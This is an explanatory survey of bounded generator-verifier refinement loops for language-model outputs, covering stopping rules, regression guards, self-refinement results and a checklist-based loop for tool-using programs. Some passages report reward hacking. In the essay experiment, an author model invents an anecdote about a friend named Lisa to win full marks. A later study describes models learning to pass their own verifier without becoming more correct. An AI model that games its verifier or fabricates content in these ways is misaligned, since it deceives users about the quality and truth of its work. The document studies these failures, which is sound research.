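# Bounded generator-verifier refinement loops for language-model outputs

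## How a bounded refinement loop works

A refinement loop is a way of improving what a language model writes. The model produces a first version, an automatic check scores it and lists its faults, the model repairs them, and the check runs again. A bounded loop follows rules, set in advance, for when it must stop. Programmers let such loops write and debug code unattended, and researchers have applied them to essays, database queries, mathematical proofs and protein designs. By mid-2026 there was a public catalogue of loops, the Loop Library. Macedo (2026) classified its fifty entries by hand in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*.

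The generator is the language model that writes the first output and usually its repairs. The verifier is the test suite, proof checker, scoring program, or language model judge that checks the output automatically. Each version of the output is a candidate, and one pass of checking and repairing a candidate is a round. True correctness means that the output does what the user asked, as judged by something better than the loop's own verifier. The loop has no access to true correctness while it runs, only to the verifier's score.

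### One round, step by step

Suppose a user asks for a function that sorts dates. The generator writes one, and the verifier runs it against ten tests. Eight pass, so the score is 8. The loop then sends the generator a new request containing the task, the code and the two failures, each with its input, expected output and actual output. The generator writes a new version, and the verifier runs the tests again. After every check, a stopping rule determines whether the loop requests another repair.

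Chakraborty, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Review, Refine, Repeat*, reduce any loop of this kind to a generator, a verifier and a feedback mechanism, and argue that methods differ mainly in the feedback. A bare "fail" gives the generator no information about what went wrong. The loop in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) translates informal mathematics into a language that a proof checker can read, and its feedback identifies the part that failed, the criterion it failed and the part to revise. Macedo concludes from the same point that a task needs a scheduled prompt rather than a loop if the result of one turn does not change the next action.

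The verifier should also examine the output from a different perspective than the generator's. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) describes a four-stage loop for office tasks (execute, observe, compare, correct) and emphasizes the observe stage most. A spreadsheet formula may not produce the result the model intended, and the fault shows only when separate code reads the finished file back. When the verifier is also a language model, designers try to separate it from the generator. *WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) uses different prompts for the two roles and, where possible, separate model calls, to reduce the risk that a model endorses its own mistakes. In Macedo's sample, half the loops rely mainly on a deterministic check such as a program's exit code, a fifth on a fixed rule such as a style checker, and only 22 percent on a model's opinion.

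### Repairing one output or drawing many

An alternative to repairing an answer is best-of-N sampling, in which the generator answers the same request N times independently, the verifier scores each answer, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This is simple, the N calls can run in parallel, and a mistake in one answer cannot spread to the others. But the generator cannot use what the verifier finds in one answer to improve another.

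A fair comparison between a refinement loop and best-of-N sampling gives both the same generation budget. Chakraborty and colleagues did this using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, to turn rough sketches of web pages into HTML. A single attempt scored 17.9 for layout similarity. With two generations, the loop scored 24.8 and best-of-N scored 21.5. With six, they scored 26.8 and 25.8, so the loop's lead shrank as the budget grew. Both methods were optimising layout similarity, so a higher score is weak evidence of a better page. But the overlap of text positions, which neither method optimised in that comparison, was also higher for the loop at six generations, at 24.9 against 22.9. The verifier in these runs scored each page against the target layout, which few real tasks provide.

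Li (2026) points out in *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* that a loop keeping its best-scoring candidate is the same as best-of-N if each new candidate doesn't depend on the one before it. Any gain over best-of-N has to come from repairs that build on the candidate they start from.

### The loop in pseudocode

Three settings determine when the loop stops. The iteration limit is the maximum number of rounds. The score threshold is the verifier score at which the loop accepts a candidate and stops. Patience is how many rounds the loop runs without a better score before it stops. The loop also stores an incumbent, the best candidate so far according to the verifier.

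```
candidate  = generate(task)
incumbent  = none
best_score = minus infinity
stale      = 0

for round = 1 to LIMIT:
    score, faults = verify(task, candidate)

    if score >= THRESHOLD:
        return candidate, "accepted"

    if score > best_score + MARGIN:      # regression guard
        incumbent  = candidate
        best_score = score
        stale      = 0
    else:
        stale = stale + 1

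    if stale >= PATIENCE:
        return incumbent, "stalled"

    if round < LIMIT:
        candidate = repair(task, candidate, faults)

return incumbent, "limit reached"
```

Real systems allow only a few rounds of repair. The loop in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* allows five repair steps and stops early after three without progress. *RubricRefine* (2026), a method for programs that call external tools, allows at most five rounds and stops after two without progress. Many loops have no rule for stopping when progress stalls. In *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), the generator writes a program that predicts how a simulated system moves. The loop runs until the program matches every recorded step to within a billionth or the repair limit is reached, which is five by default.

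The second value the pseudocode returns, the end state, matters as much as the first. Macedo found that 74 percent of the catalogued loops name their end states, and he insists that an exhausted budget must never count as success. If a loop returns its incumbent without the label "limit reached", the user may mistake a failed search for a finished job.

Suppose the threshold is 9, the patience is 2, the limit is 5 and the margin is 0, and the candidates score 6, 8, 5 and 7.

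| Round | Score | Incumbent's score | Rounds without a better score | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | repair |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 | repair |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 1 | repair |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 2 | stop, patience used up |

The loop stops after round 4, one round short of its limit, without any output reaching the threshold. It returns the output that scored 8, whereas a loop that returns its last output would return the one that scored 7.

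### Regression guards

The difference between those two outcomes is a regression guard, a rule that keeps the current candidate unless a new one meets a stated standard. The loosest form places no limits on the repairs and simply returns the best-scoring candidate at the end of the run. *iTAG* (2026), which generates text to fit a given diagram of causes and effects, works this way. It stops with success when the verifier finds no remaining fault. If ten repairs don't achieve that, it returns the best version it has visited and records a failure. 99.1 percent of its runs succeed.

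A stricter rule requires a minimum margin of improvement in every round. Chakraborty and colleagues accept any improvement above zero. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) have the verifier vote several times on each candidate. When they cannot trust their estimates of the verifier's error rates, they replace the incumbent only if the new candidate wins by a sufficient margin. The margin helps prevent replacements based on noise, but it can also reject real improvements. With a margin of 3 in the example, neither the 8 nor the 5 replaces the 6, and the loop stops after round 3 and returns the 6.

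Coding agents edit files in place, so their guard is a rollback. The system saves a copy of the last version that passed its checks and restores it when a repair fails. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) tests such a rule and distinguishes between finding a correct program at some point in the run and still having it at the end, which a single success rate does not do.

A total score can also rise while one of its components falls. Suppose the 6 is 2 points for speed plus 4 for accuracy, and the 8 is 5 for speed plus 3 for accuracy. A guard that rejects any revision that lowers a component score would keep the 6. Macedo recommends using this kind of guard in everyday programming by changing one thing, rerunning all the checks, and keeping the change only if nothing else regressed. *JANUS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a related rule to web server defences, where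 a new configuration must block every attack collected so far and keep disruption to legitimate use within fixed limits. A rejected configuration never replaces the current one, but the generator receives the reasons for the rejection.

Strict guards reject most candidates. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, ran 32 rounds of edits to a system that writes verifiers and kept an edit only if it improved results on a separate set of validation tasks. Only four edits met that test. Some designers worry, however, that a loop that never accepts a worse candidate will get stuck on a mediocre one from which every small change looks worse. The most elaborate variant in *Iterative Definition Refinement for Zero-Shot Classification via LLM-Based Semantic Prototype Optimization* (2026) therefore accepts a worse candidate with probability exp(−loss/T), where T is a setting that shrinks as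 the run goes on. Moving from the candidate that scored 8 to the one that scored 5 is a loss of 3, which the loop would accept 37 percent of the time at T = 3 and 5 percent of the time at T = 1.

The pseudocode also stores the incumbent's score and never measures it again, which matters when scores are noisy. Li contrasts this with loops that re-score the incumbent beside each new candidate on a fresh sample. Re-scoring takes two evaluations per step instead of one, and an unlucky draw can make the loop discard the better candidate. Storing the score avoids the extra evaluation, but a score that was high by luck is never corrected, and every later candidate has to beat it.

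### Which candidate to repair next

A loop can store its best candidate but repair a different one. The pseudocode repairs the latest candidate, so in the example, repairing the 5-point candidate produced the 7-point one, even though the 8-point one was stored. The loop in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* also repairs the latest candidate. Each of its repair requests contains the specification, the current code and the current failures, but no record of earlier attempts.

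Chakraborty and colleagues start each repair from the best candidate so far and also show the generator the worst one as an example to avoid. Starting from the best candidate keeps the loop from building on a bad repair, but the generator may see the same program several times and fail on it in the same way each time.

Early work on code repair mostly used simple, fixed policies. A greedy policy always repairs the program that passes the most tests. A breadth-first policy repairs every program at one depth before going deeper, and a fixed-width policy starts with several programs and repairs each line of descent in turn. These policies brought only marginal gains over plain repeated sampling. In 2024, Tang, Hu and colleagues recast the choice as a bandit problem in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*. In a bandit problem, a gambler must divide a budget among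 slot machines with unknown odds. Here, each program is a machine and each repair attempt is a pull of its lever. Every repair that fails to solve the task adds another machine, because it produces a new program that the model could repair.

Their method, REx, gives each program a probability distribution over the chance that its next repair solves the task:

Beta(1 + C·h, 1 + C·(1 − h) + N)

Here h is the fraction of tests the program passes, N is the number of failed repairs made from it so far, and C sets how much the test results count. In each step, REx draws one random number from every program's distribution and repairs the program with the highest draw. The mean of the distribution is (1 + C·h)/(2 + C + N). With C = 10, a program that passes 80 percent of the tests starts with a mean of 9/12, or 0.75, and one that passes 60 percent starts at 7/12, or about 0.58. After four failed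 repairs, the first program's mean falls to 9/16, or about 0.56, so the second program has the higher mean if it has not yet been repaired. Because the draws are random, every program keeps some chance of being selected.

The procedure takes about ten lines of Python. Tang and colleagues tested it, mainly with GPT-4, on programming contests, visual puzzles and a software verification problem. It typically needed 1.5 to 5 times fewer model calls than the alternatives, though it usually solved only modestly more problems in the end, and there was no speed-up on introductory programming problems. The second-best policy varied by domain, which is some argument for a rule that adapts.

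### When the 8 is wrong and the 7 is right

In the example with four scores, the second candidate, which scored 8, might contain an error that the verifier missed, while the fourth, which scored 7, might do exactly what the user asked but have lost points for an unusual format. The guard would then discard a correct output and deliver an incorrect one, even though it worked as designed, because it only ensures that the recorded score never falls. Li notes that in loops that store the incumbent's score, that score can only rise, but this does not imply that true quality keeps improving. The recorded score may also overstate the incumbent's quality, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

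A verifier can pass an incorrect candidate, which is a false acceptance, or fail a correct one, which is a false rejection. If the threshold in the example had been 8, the loop would have stopped in round 2 with a false acceptance and never generated the correct candidate. With the threshold at 9, the verdict on the 7 is a false rejection.

Both errors occur in professionally built verifiers. Zhang and colleagues audited the official checkers of several benchmarks, which are standard collections of test tasks. One checker compared five summary counts and gave full marks to a program that had assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". Another, a language model that compared answers with reference facts, rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference on 47 of 500 tasks. The balance between the two errors depends on the verifier. *Verification Mirage* (2026) examined models that answered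 questions about medical images and then verified their own answers. Their odds of accepting an incorrect answer were 56 times their odds of rejecting a correct one.

Telling the two cases apart requires a held-out check, which consists of tests, items or judges that the loop never used for feedback or selection. Gao and colleagues, for instance, let the generator see one set of tests and kept another hidden until all the runs were complete. They caution that their hidden tests came from the same construction process as others in the study, so a blind spot in that process could affect all of them. A check also stops being held out once it is used for selection. If the user runs one on the 8 and the 7 and picks the 7 because of the result, they need a fresh check to get an unbiased estimate of how good the 7 is.

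### Why the loop needs limits

The plainest reason to limit the number of rounds is cost. In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) ran ten rounds of repair on 50 programming tasks with three small commercial models, scoring each program for speed and memory use once it passed its tests. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, but spending grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, at between a quarter of a cent and one cent each. The most common stopping rule in the literature is nevertheless a fixed number of rounds. They show that if gains shrink as the score rises and the loop keeps its best candidate, the best rule is a constant threshold, under which the loop continues only while the expected gain in score, multiplied by the dollar value of a point, exceeds the price of a round. If a perfect score of 1 is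 worth a dollar and a round costs one cent, another round is worthwhile only if it is expected to add more than 0.01 to the score. On 50 further tasks, a threshold set this way gave the best balance of score and cost in every configuration they tried, though the calculation assumes the score is accurate.

A loop can also bring back an error it has already fixed. Gao and colleagues describe a program that was supposed to shift letters by 4 places but shifted them by 12. One repair fixed it, but the loop then supplied a failure report from the earlier version, and the next repair put the 12 back. Without a patience rule or a budget, such a loop can run until the money runs out. Even a loop that supplies current reports can make candidates worse, because a repair may break something that worked. The repair rate is the chance that one repair makes an incorrect candidate correct, and the damage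 rate is the chance that it makes a correct one incorrect. Once enough candidates are correct, another round breaks more of them than it fixes, on average.

The last reason to limit the number of rounds is that each one gives an incorrect candidate another chance to pass the verifier. If the verifier falsely accepts 5 percent of incorrect candidates, and its errors are independent from one candidate to the next, then a loop that produces only incorrect candidates has a 23 percent chance of an acceptance within five rounds and a 40 percent chance within ten. Assuming independence is optimistic when the loop passes the verifier's feedback to the generator. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) argues that a generator that adapts to past verdicts can find the verifier's weak points, and that a verifier that is reliable on isolated queries can accumulate false acceptances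 when it is reused. An iteration limit caps the number of attempts, but it also means giving up on some tasks that one more repair would have solved.

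## Answers and essays revised under a model's own feedback

A model can verify its own output when given a different prompt, without tests, reference answers or a second model. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) built such a loop in *Self-Refine*, where one model uses three prompts to generate an output, give feedback on it, and revise it according to that feedback. The prompts include examples of specific feedback, such as a comment that a program adds up the numbers from 1 to N in a slow loop and could use the formula N(N+1)/2 instead. Each revision prompt also contains all the earlier drafts and the feedback on them. The loop stops when the feedback indicates that the draft is good enough, or after four rounds. It normally returns the last draft, even if an earlier one was better.

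Self-Refine tested the loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the gains were largest on tasks where many different outputs would be acceptable. In a dialogue task, GPT-4's refined replies won 74.6 percent of head-to-head comparisons with its first replies. When GPT-4 had to write a passage containing 20 to 30 given concepts, its coverage of them rose from 15 to 45 percent. Most of the gains came in the early rounds. Averaged over the three models, the score for speeding up programs rose from 22.0 to 27.0 in the first round and by only 1.8 points in the next two.

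GPT-4's score on grade-school mathematics rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 percent. For 94 percent of the maths problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain exceeded 5 points, so the models could repair some errors that they could not find. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failed revisions of programs and maths answers. Bad feedback caused 94 percent of the failures, and poor revision after good feedback caused the other 6 percent.

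### Right answers turned wrong

Later in 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues, a group led from Google DeepMind, tested whether models could correct their reasoning without outside help. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, they had four models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again, for up to two rounds. Accuracy on grade-school maths fell for every model.

| Model | First answer | After round 1 | After round 2 |
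|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

GPT-3.5's worst result came on multiple-choice questions about everyday common sense, where one round of self-review cut its accuracy from 75.8 to 38.1 percent. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, so a request to find problems with an answer can push the model towards one of them. Softer wording reduced the loss in some cases, but none of the review prompts tested improved accuracy.

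Earlier studies had reported large improvements on the same tests. Huang and colleagues found that the loops in those studies checked the answer against the answer key after each round and stopped as soon as it was correct, so they could never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. With the key, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8 to 89.7 percent.

They also questioned one of the biggest gains in *Self-Refine*. In the task with 20 to 30 concepts, the first prompt did not make clear that the passage had to include all of them, and the feedback then included instructions to add the missing ones. When they added that requirement to the first prompt, GPT-3.5's first drafts covered 81.8 percent of the concepts, and refining those drafts with the loop lowered coverage to 75.1 percent. In this task at least, much of the apparent benefit of feedback came from clearer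 instructions.

### The essay experiment

Essays have no answer key, so a rising verifier score may be the only sign of progress a user sees. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) compared such scores with human ratings. Reward hacking means raising the score that stands in for a goal without getting closer to the goal.

The experiment used 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications. Separate instances of the same model, given different instructions, acted as author and judge. The researchers ran the experiment once with GPT-3.5 and once with GPT-4. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 overall and on each of four rubric items: conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style. It also wrote suggestions, and the author then rewrote the essay. This repeated for exactly five rounds, with no score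 threshold, patience rule or regression guard.

The researchers also varied how much history each role could see. The author and the judge each saw either one or three previous rounds, which makes four combinations and 92 runs per model.

They hired 23 human raters through the freelancing site Upwork, all native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject. Applicants first had to pass a trial on essays of known quality. Three raters scored every essay using the same rubric as the models, and no rater saw two versions from the same run. They also used the same language model as an "offline" judge, which scored one essay at a time without the history.

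With GPT-3.5, the judge inside the loop and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed well above the human ones and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The paper shows the gap in graphs but does not state its size in points. Both sets of scores kept rising only on conventions. On the other three items, human scores either levelled off after one revision or declined towards the end. A regression guard based on the judge's score would have offered little protection, because that score stayed high as the essays got worse.

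Whether the author and judge saw the same history mattered more than how much they saw. When both saw the same number of past rounds, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and more so with three rounds than with one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that the two roles make the same misjudgements because they are the same model. That can't be the whole explanation, since the offline judge was also the same model and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The simplest precaution is therefore to have a fresh instance, with no record of earlier drafts or feedback, score the final candidate.

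GPT-4 showed a milder version of the problem. Its scores exceeded the human scores in the middle rounds, but the human scores later rose too. Two models are too few to establish that larger models are less prone to this problem, and the study never had one model judge another's output.

Two sample runs in the paper's appendix show problems that the averages hide. In the GPT-3.5 run, the author's third revision was a word-for-word copy of its second, although the prompt prohibited copying. The judge lowered the mark for details from 9 to 7 on the identical text. In the GPT-4 run, the judge asked for personal anecdotes, and the author invented a hard semester at college and a friend named Lisa who was a successful lawyer. The judge called Lisa's story a "real-world example" and gave the essay full marks on every item. An applicant who submitted that essay would be lying about their own life,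 but the rubric had no item for truth, so human raters using it had no reason to lower the score either.

It may help to hide the candidate from the verifier, as well as the history. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a training experiment, not a revision loop, in which a 12-billion-parameter model learned to write maths answers that would pass its own judgement. In three of five runs, the pass rate rose from about 65 percent to between 81 and 86 percent, while the share of correct answers stayed near 24 percent. A different verifier, which solved each problem before seeing the answer, passed only about 0.5 percent of the incorrect answers, but this method only works where the verifier can solve the problem.

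### How a mostly accurate verifier does harm

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether a model notices an error, finds it and fixes it. They tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on six sets of maths, science and common-sense questions. In their loop, the model reasons in separate numbered steps. If it judges its answer wrong, it names the first step it considers faulty. The loop then discards that step and everything after it, and the model writes a new ending.

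Models located the faulty step fairly well. In 60 to 80 percent of cases, the step a model named was at or before the first error identified by a panel of three stronger models, so the part the loop kept contained no errors by the panel's standard. The rate was only 30 to 45 percent when models had reasoned in ordinary running text.

The loop's weak point was deciding whether to revise. In most cases the models' verdicts on their own answers were 60 to 80 percent accurate, yet the loop broke more answers than it fixed. This happens because the result also depends on how well the model redoes the answers it flags. Suppose 60 of 100 first answers are correct and 40 are incorrect, and the verifier judges 70 percent of each group accurately. It flags 28 of the incorrect answers and 18 of the correct ones, so the model has to answer those 46 problems again. The 28 are mostly problems it finds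 hard, so it might get only 4 of them right. If it also gets 6 of the 18 wrong, the loop has broken 6 answers and fixed 4.

Verifiers are more likely to reject correct answers in later rounds, because the correct answers they recognise leave the loop at once and those that remain are likely to be ones they tend to reject. Samanta and colleagues found that the share of correct answers preserved collapsed over the rounds, while the share of incorrect answers flagged rose. Overall accuracy can still be high when most of the remaining answers are incorrect. With 40 incorrect answers and 10 correct ones left, a verifier that flags 36 of the incorrect answers and preserves only 3 of the correct ones is 78 percent accurate.

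They then tried taking nine votes from the model on each answer, with three different rules for when the votes should trigger a revision.

| When the loop revises | Incorrect answers flagged | Correct answers preserved | Correct first answers broken | Incorrect first answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single check says "wrong" | 68.3% | 66.9% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Any of nine votes says "wrong" | 94.6% | 30.9% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
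| A majority says "wrong" | 70.2% | 69.9% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine say "wrong" | 34.7% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

Roughly half of the first answers were correct, so the last two columns describe groups of similar size, and every rule lost more correct answers than it gained. The majority rule hardly improved on a single check, which was right about 68 percent of the time. If the nine votes had made independent errors, a majority would have been right about 87 percent of the time, but the actual figure was 70 percent. The votes evidently tend to be wrong together, and repeating the question does not remove an error that the model makes consistently.

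Checking how the loop had ended did help. When it ended because the model judged its latest answer correct, it had fixed 6.4 percent of the incorrect first answers and broken 2.5 percent of the correct ones. It had broken 77 percent of the correct ones when it ran out of rounds, and 51 percent when the model judged an answer wrong but then could not name a faulty step. The researchers therefore added a regression guard that returns the first answer in the last two cases, based on how the loop ended rather than on a score.

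For the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, much of the benefit came from the guard. On 100 problems from a US mathematics competition, 65 percent of its first answers, written in numbered steps, were correct. The loop without the guard reduced this to 46 percent, while the loop with the guard raised it to 67 percent, a gain of two problems over the first answers.

The same loop appears to work far better when its verifier is an answer key, which raised the smallest model's score on graduate-level science questions from 22 to 63 percent. But those questions are multiple choice, so a loop that revises until it reaches the correct option would raise the score even if the model were guessing.

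### Stronger models and easier checks

Self-review remains unreliable on open-ended work, even with more capable models. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on *RefineBench*, a set of 1,000 problems ranging from bar-exam essays to statistics. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets them all. The models could revise their answers over five turns without seeing the checklist. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate rose from 29.5 to 31.3 percent and GPT-5's from 27.5 to 29.1 percent, while GPT-4.1's fell from 23.4 to 21.8 percent.

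When the researchers told the models which checklist items they had missed, Claude Opus 4.1's score rose from 18.7 to 98.4 percent. That score is weak evidence of better answers, because the feedback and the final mark came from the same checklist. In a more informative test, the researchers disclosed only half of the items and held out the rest as a check. The models fixed the disclosed faults but still struggled with the held-out items.

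Self-review helps when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) let five models revise their answers once on several kinds of task. The clearest gains came on satisfiability problems, which ask for a set of true and false values that makes a logical formula hold. Finding these values can be very hard, but a model can check them by substituting them into the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6 to 93.6 percent without the revision making any correct answer wrong, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rose from 97 to 100 percent.

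On difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, by contrast, Haiku changed 12.75 percent of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25 percent from right to wrong. In the word game Codenames, it replaced its first clue in about 99 percent of turns and scored lower as a result. Pooled over the five models, revised answers still scored higher than first answers on every benchmark. But Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with drawing several answers using the same amount of compute, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt rather than from the review.

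The widest survey so far, Zhang's *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), examined 29 open models on three tests, for 82 combinations of model and test. One unconditional revision lowered accuracy in 39 of them, nearly half, including 20 of the 28 on a yes-or-no reading test. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had few errors to fix, having first answered 1,220 of 1,319 maths problems correctly, and its revision corrected 27 wrong answers but made 31 right ones wrong.

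The errors of strong models may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) compared three older models and found that the most accurate one corrected 5 of its 30 errors (17 percent), while GPT-3.5 corrected 27 percent of its 168. The difference could be due to chance, since the most accurate model made only 30 errors.

In Zhang's survey, revision raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on grade-school maths from 17.4 to 43.0 percent, but it also spoiled 19 percent of the answers that had been correct. Zhang also trained classifiers to predict whether a revision was worth requesting, using signals from the first answer such as the model's confidence. On the reading test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8 percent with its first answers, 72.3 percent when it revised everything, and 86.0 percent when the classifier decided which answers to revise. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on questions about cause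 and effect, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1 to 83.7 percent, but accuracy stayed at 56.1 percent when the classifier decided. Zhang describes the classifier results as exploratory because the surviving records do not establish that every evaluation was independent of the data used to tune the classifier.

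## Tool-using programs scored against a task-specific checklist

Bad feedback caused most of the failures in Self-Refine, where the model commented on its own drafts in free form. In *RubricRefine*, one model also checks its own work, but it first writes a checklist for the task and then scores each draft against it. Researchers at the defence company Anduril Industries designed this loop for AI agents that act by writing short programs. Such a program might search for flights, pass the arrival date to a hotel service and add up the total cost in one run.

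The researchers assume that the agent may run its program only once. A faulty program might book a room before it fails, and the repaired version might then book another. In *Gecko*, Zhang, Li and colleagues likewise warn that refining tool calls with the results of real tools can be expensive and have unsafe side effects, and they use a simulated environment instead. The Anduril loop does all checking and repair before the single run, and it needs no simulation because its verifier only reads the code.

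Running the program would often not reveal a fault, because a program can call the wrong tool, pass a value in the wrong form, or do two steps in the wrong order and still print a wrong answer without an error message.

### From checklist to repair

The model writes the checklist from the user's instruction and the documentation of the available tools. The list contains four kinds of rule:

- Tool-choice rules require the program to use the documented tool for a job instead of its own substitute.
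- Output rules fix the form of the final answer, such as a bare number with no sentence around it.
- Call rules require each call to match the tool's documented signature, meaning the names, number and order of its inputs.
- Provenance rules require every value to come from the instruction or from an earlier tool's result, so a program can't use an invented exchange rate.

The checklist stays the same in every round so that the generator has a fixed standard to meet. The verifier marks each item as a pass or a fail with a reason, lists the critical failures, suggests repairs and gives a score from 1 to 10. A program that lacks a required step or tool call can score at most 4. One that has all the main steps but fails any critical check can score at most 7. Scores of 8 and 9 are for programs with only minor faults. If every required item passes and there are no critical failures, the score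 must be 10. The caps are instructions in the verifier's prompt, and no separate code enforces them.

Each repair request is a new prompt containing the task, the tool documentation, the checklist, the latest program and its feedback. It tells the generator to fix critical failures first. The loop stops when a program scores 10, after two rounds without improvement, or after five rounds in total. The first program counts as round 1, so there are at most four repairs. The agent then runs the highest-scoring program.

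In the paper's main example, the agent needs a hotel in city B that has a gym but no pool. The first program passes "-pool" to the booking tool as a preference, which breaks the tool's rules but would run without an error. The verifier marks that checklist item as failed and suggests requesting only a gym, then filtering out hotels with a pool. The second program does this and scores 10, so the loop stops and the agent runs it.

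The cap at 7 can make the patience rule stop the loop even though a repair has removed a critical fault. Suppose a program has two critical faults and scores 7. A repair that removes one still can't score more than 7, so the loop records a round without progress. If the next repair doesn't score higher either, the loop stops in round 3 and the agent runs the first program, which has both faults. The algorithm also returns the program without an end state, so the agent runs a program with a known critical fault just as it would run an accepted one. When a wrong booking is expensive, running nothing might be better, but the researchers did not test this.

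### Results on 48 tasks

The main test used 48 tasks from M3ToolEval, a benchmark of 82 tasks in five domains introduced in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024). The 48 tasks fall into four families: planning trips, decoding messages, analysing DNA sequences and calculating trades. A task counts as solved if the program's output matches the reference answer exactly. The researchers tested seven models with ten trials each, although some comparisons for Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rest on three or four trials. Each repair loop could run for up to five rounds.

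| Method | Mean success |
|---|---|
| One program, no checking | 62% |
| Self-Refine (free-form comments) | 64% |
| Best of five programs, scored with a task-specific checklist | 69% |
| Repair after running the program | 73% |
| Repair with one fixed checklist for all tasks | 78% |
| Repair with a task-specific checklist | 86% |

Self-Refine's average combines drops in success on five of the models with large gains on the two open-weight ones, from 50 to 71 percent on Gemma-4-26B and from 47 to 65 percent on Qwen.

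The researchers tested repair after execution on only five models, and gave it an advantage by letting it run the program several times. About 64 percent of tasks succeeded on the first run, and about 29 percent still failed after all five runs. The researchers explain that when a program returns a wrong answer without an error, the generator has no feedback to use for a repair. But they describe this baseline inconsistently. In one passage it revises after seeing the output or the error, and in another it retries only after an error, in which case it could not have repaired a wrong answer that raised no error.

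The checklist helped most where tools depend on each other's results. On trip planning, which takes three linked calls, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 47 to 89 percent, while on trade calculations it stayed at 75 percent. With GPT-4.1, the loop took 30 seconds and cost about 14 cents per task, compared with 1.7 seconds and less than half a cent for a single attempt.

Ten trials on the same 48 tasks measure how much the results vary when the generator's random choices change. They are weaker evidence of how the loop would perform on other tasks. The 8-point advantage of the task-specific checklist over the fixed one is equivalent to about four of the 48 tasks.

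### Hints in the prompts

Huang and colleagues showed that part of Self-Refine's apparent gain came from instructions that the first prompt had left unclear. A similar doubt applies here, because the prompts for writing the checklist, scoring and repair contain long lists of rules with examples from the benchmark's own tools. The repair prompt includes an example of how to correct a malformed hotel booking in city B with a gym and a pool. It also includes an instruction to print DNA counts without a label, which matters when the output has to match the reference exactly.

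One decoding task shows how much such hints might matter. The instruction describes a message that was converted to hexadecimal and then encoded with a Caesar cipher that shifts each letter by two places. The encoded text is 4d4f5252. GPT-4.1's first program undid the cipher and then the hexadecimal, which is the correct order for reversing the steps as described. But the reference answer comes from decoding the hexadecimal first, which gives MORR, and then shifting each letter back by two, which gives KMPP. The verifier scored the first program 3 out of 10 for having the steps in the wrong order. The repaired program scored 10 and matched the reference.

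The prompt for writing checklists illustrates correct style with a call that applies the cipher tool to a variable named "decoded" with a shift of 2, which is the second step of the expected solution. The model may have inferred the order of the steps from the text itself, which looks like plain hexadecimal, but the example could also have suggested it.

The results table has no baseline that makes a single attempt with all of these rules in its prompt, so it can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the extra instructions. On the four OpenAI models, nearly all of the improvement came from allowing a second round, which raised success by 17 points. Either effect could explain this gain, since the second round introduces both the feedback and the repair prompt.

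The researchers also removed one kind of rule at a time from all three prompts, but their two reports give different results. In one, which covered four models, removing the output rules consistently lowered success, by 9 points on average. In the other, which covered two models, removing those rules had no reliable effect. Only removing the call rules lowered success on both models, by about 6 points for GPT-4o and 14 for GPT-4.1-mini.

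### Choosing among five independent programs

A checklist can be used to guide repairs or to choose the best output in best-of-N sampling. The checklist survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes both uses. With the task-specific checklist and five programs per task, best-of-N sampling averaged 69 percent, 17 points below the repair loop.

One reason is that often none of the five programs was correct. Gemma almost never solved a trip-planning task in a single attempt. Of the 135 sets of five programs examined for these tasks, only 13 contained a program that scored 10, and in all 13 the selected program was wrong. With the same model, the repair loop solved 83 percent of trip-planning tasks, because the generator could correct the specific items that had failed.

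Ranking also requires higher-scoring programs to be correct more often across the whole scale, since the best of five programs may score only 6 or 8. Gemma's scores did not meet this requirement in its repair runs, where 60 percent of the programs that scored 6 were correct and none of those that scored 8 were. The paper does not give the number of programs at each score, so the zero may come from very few programs.

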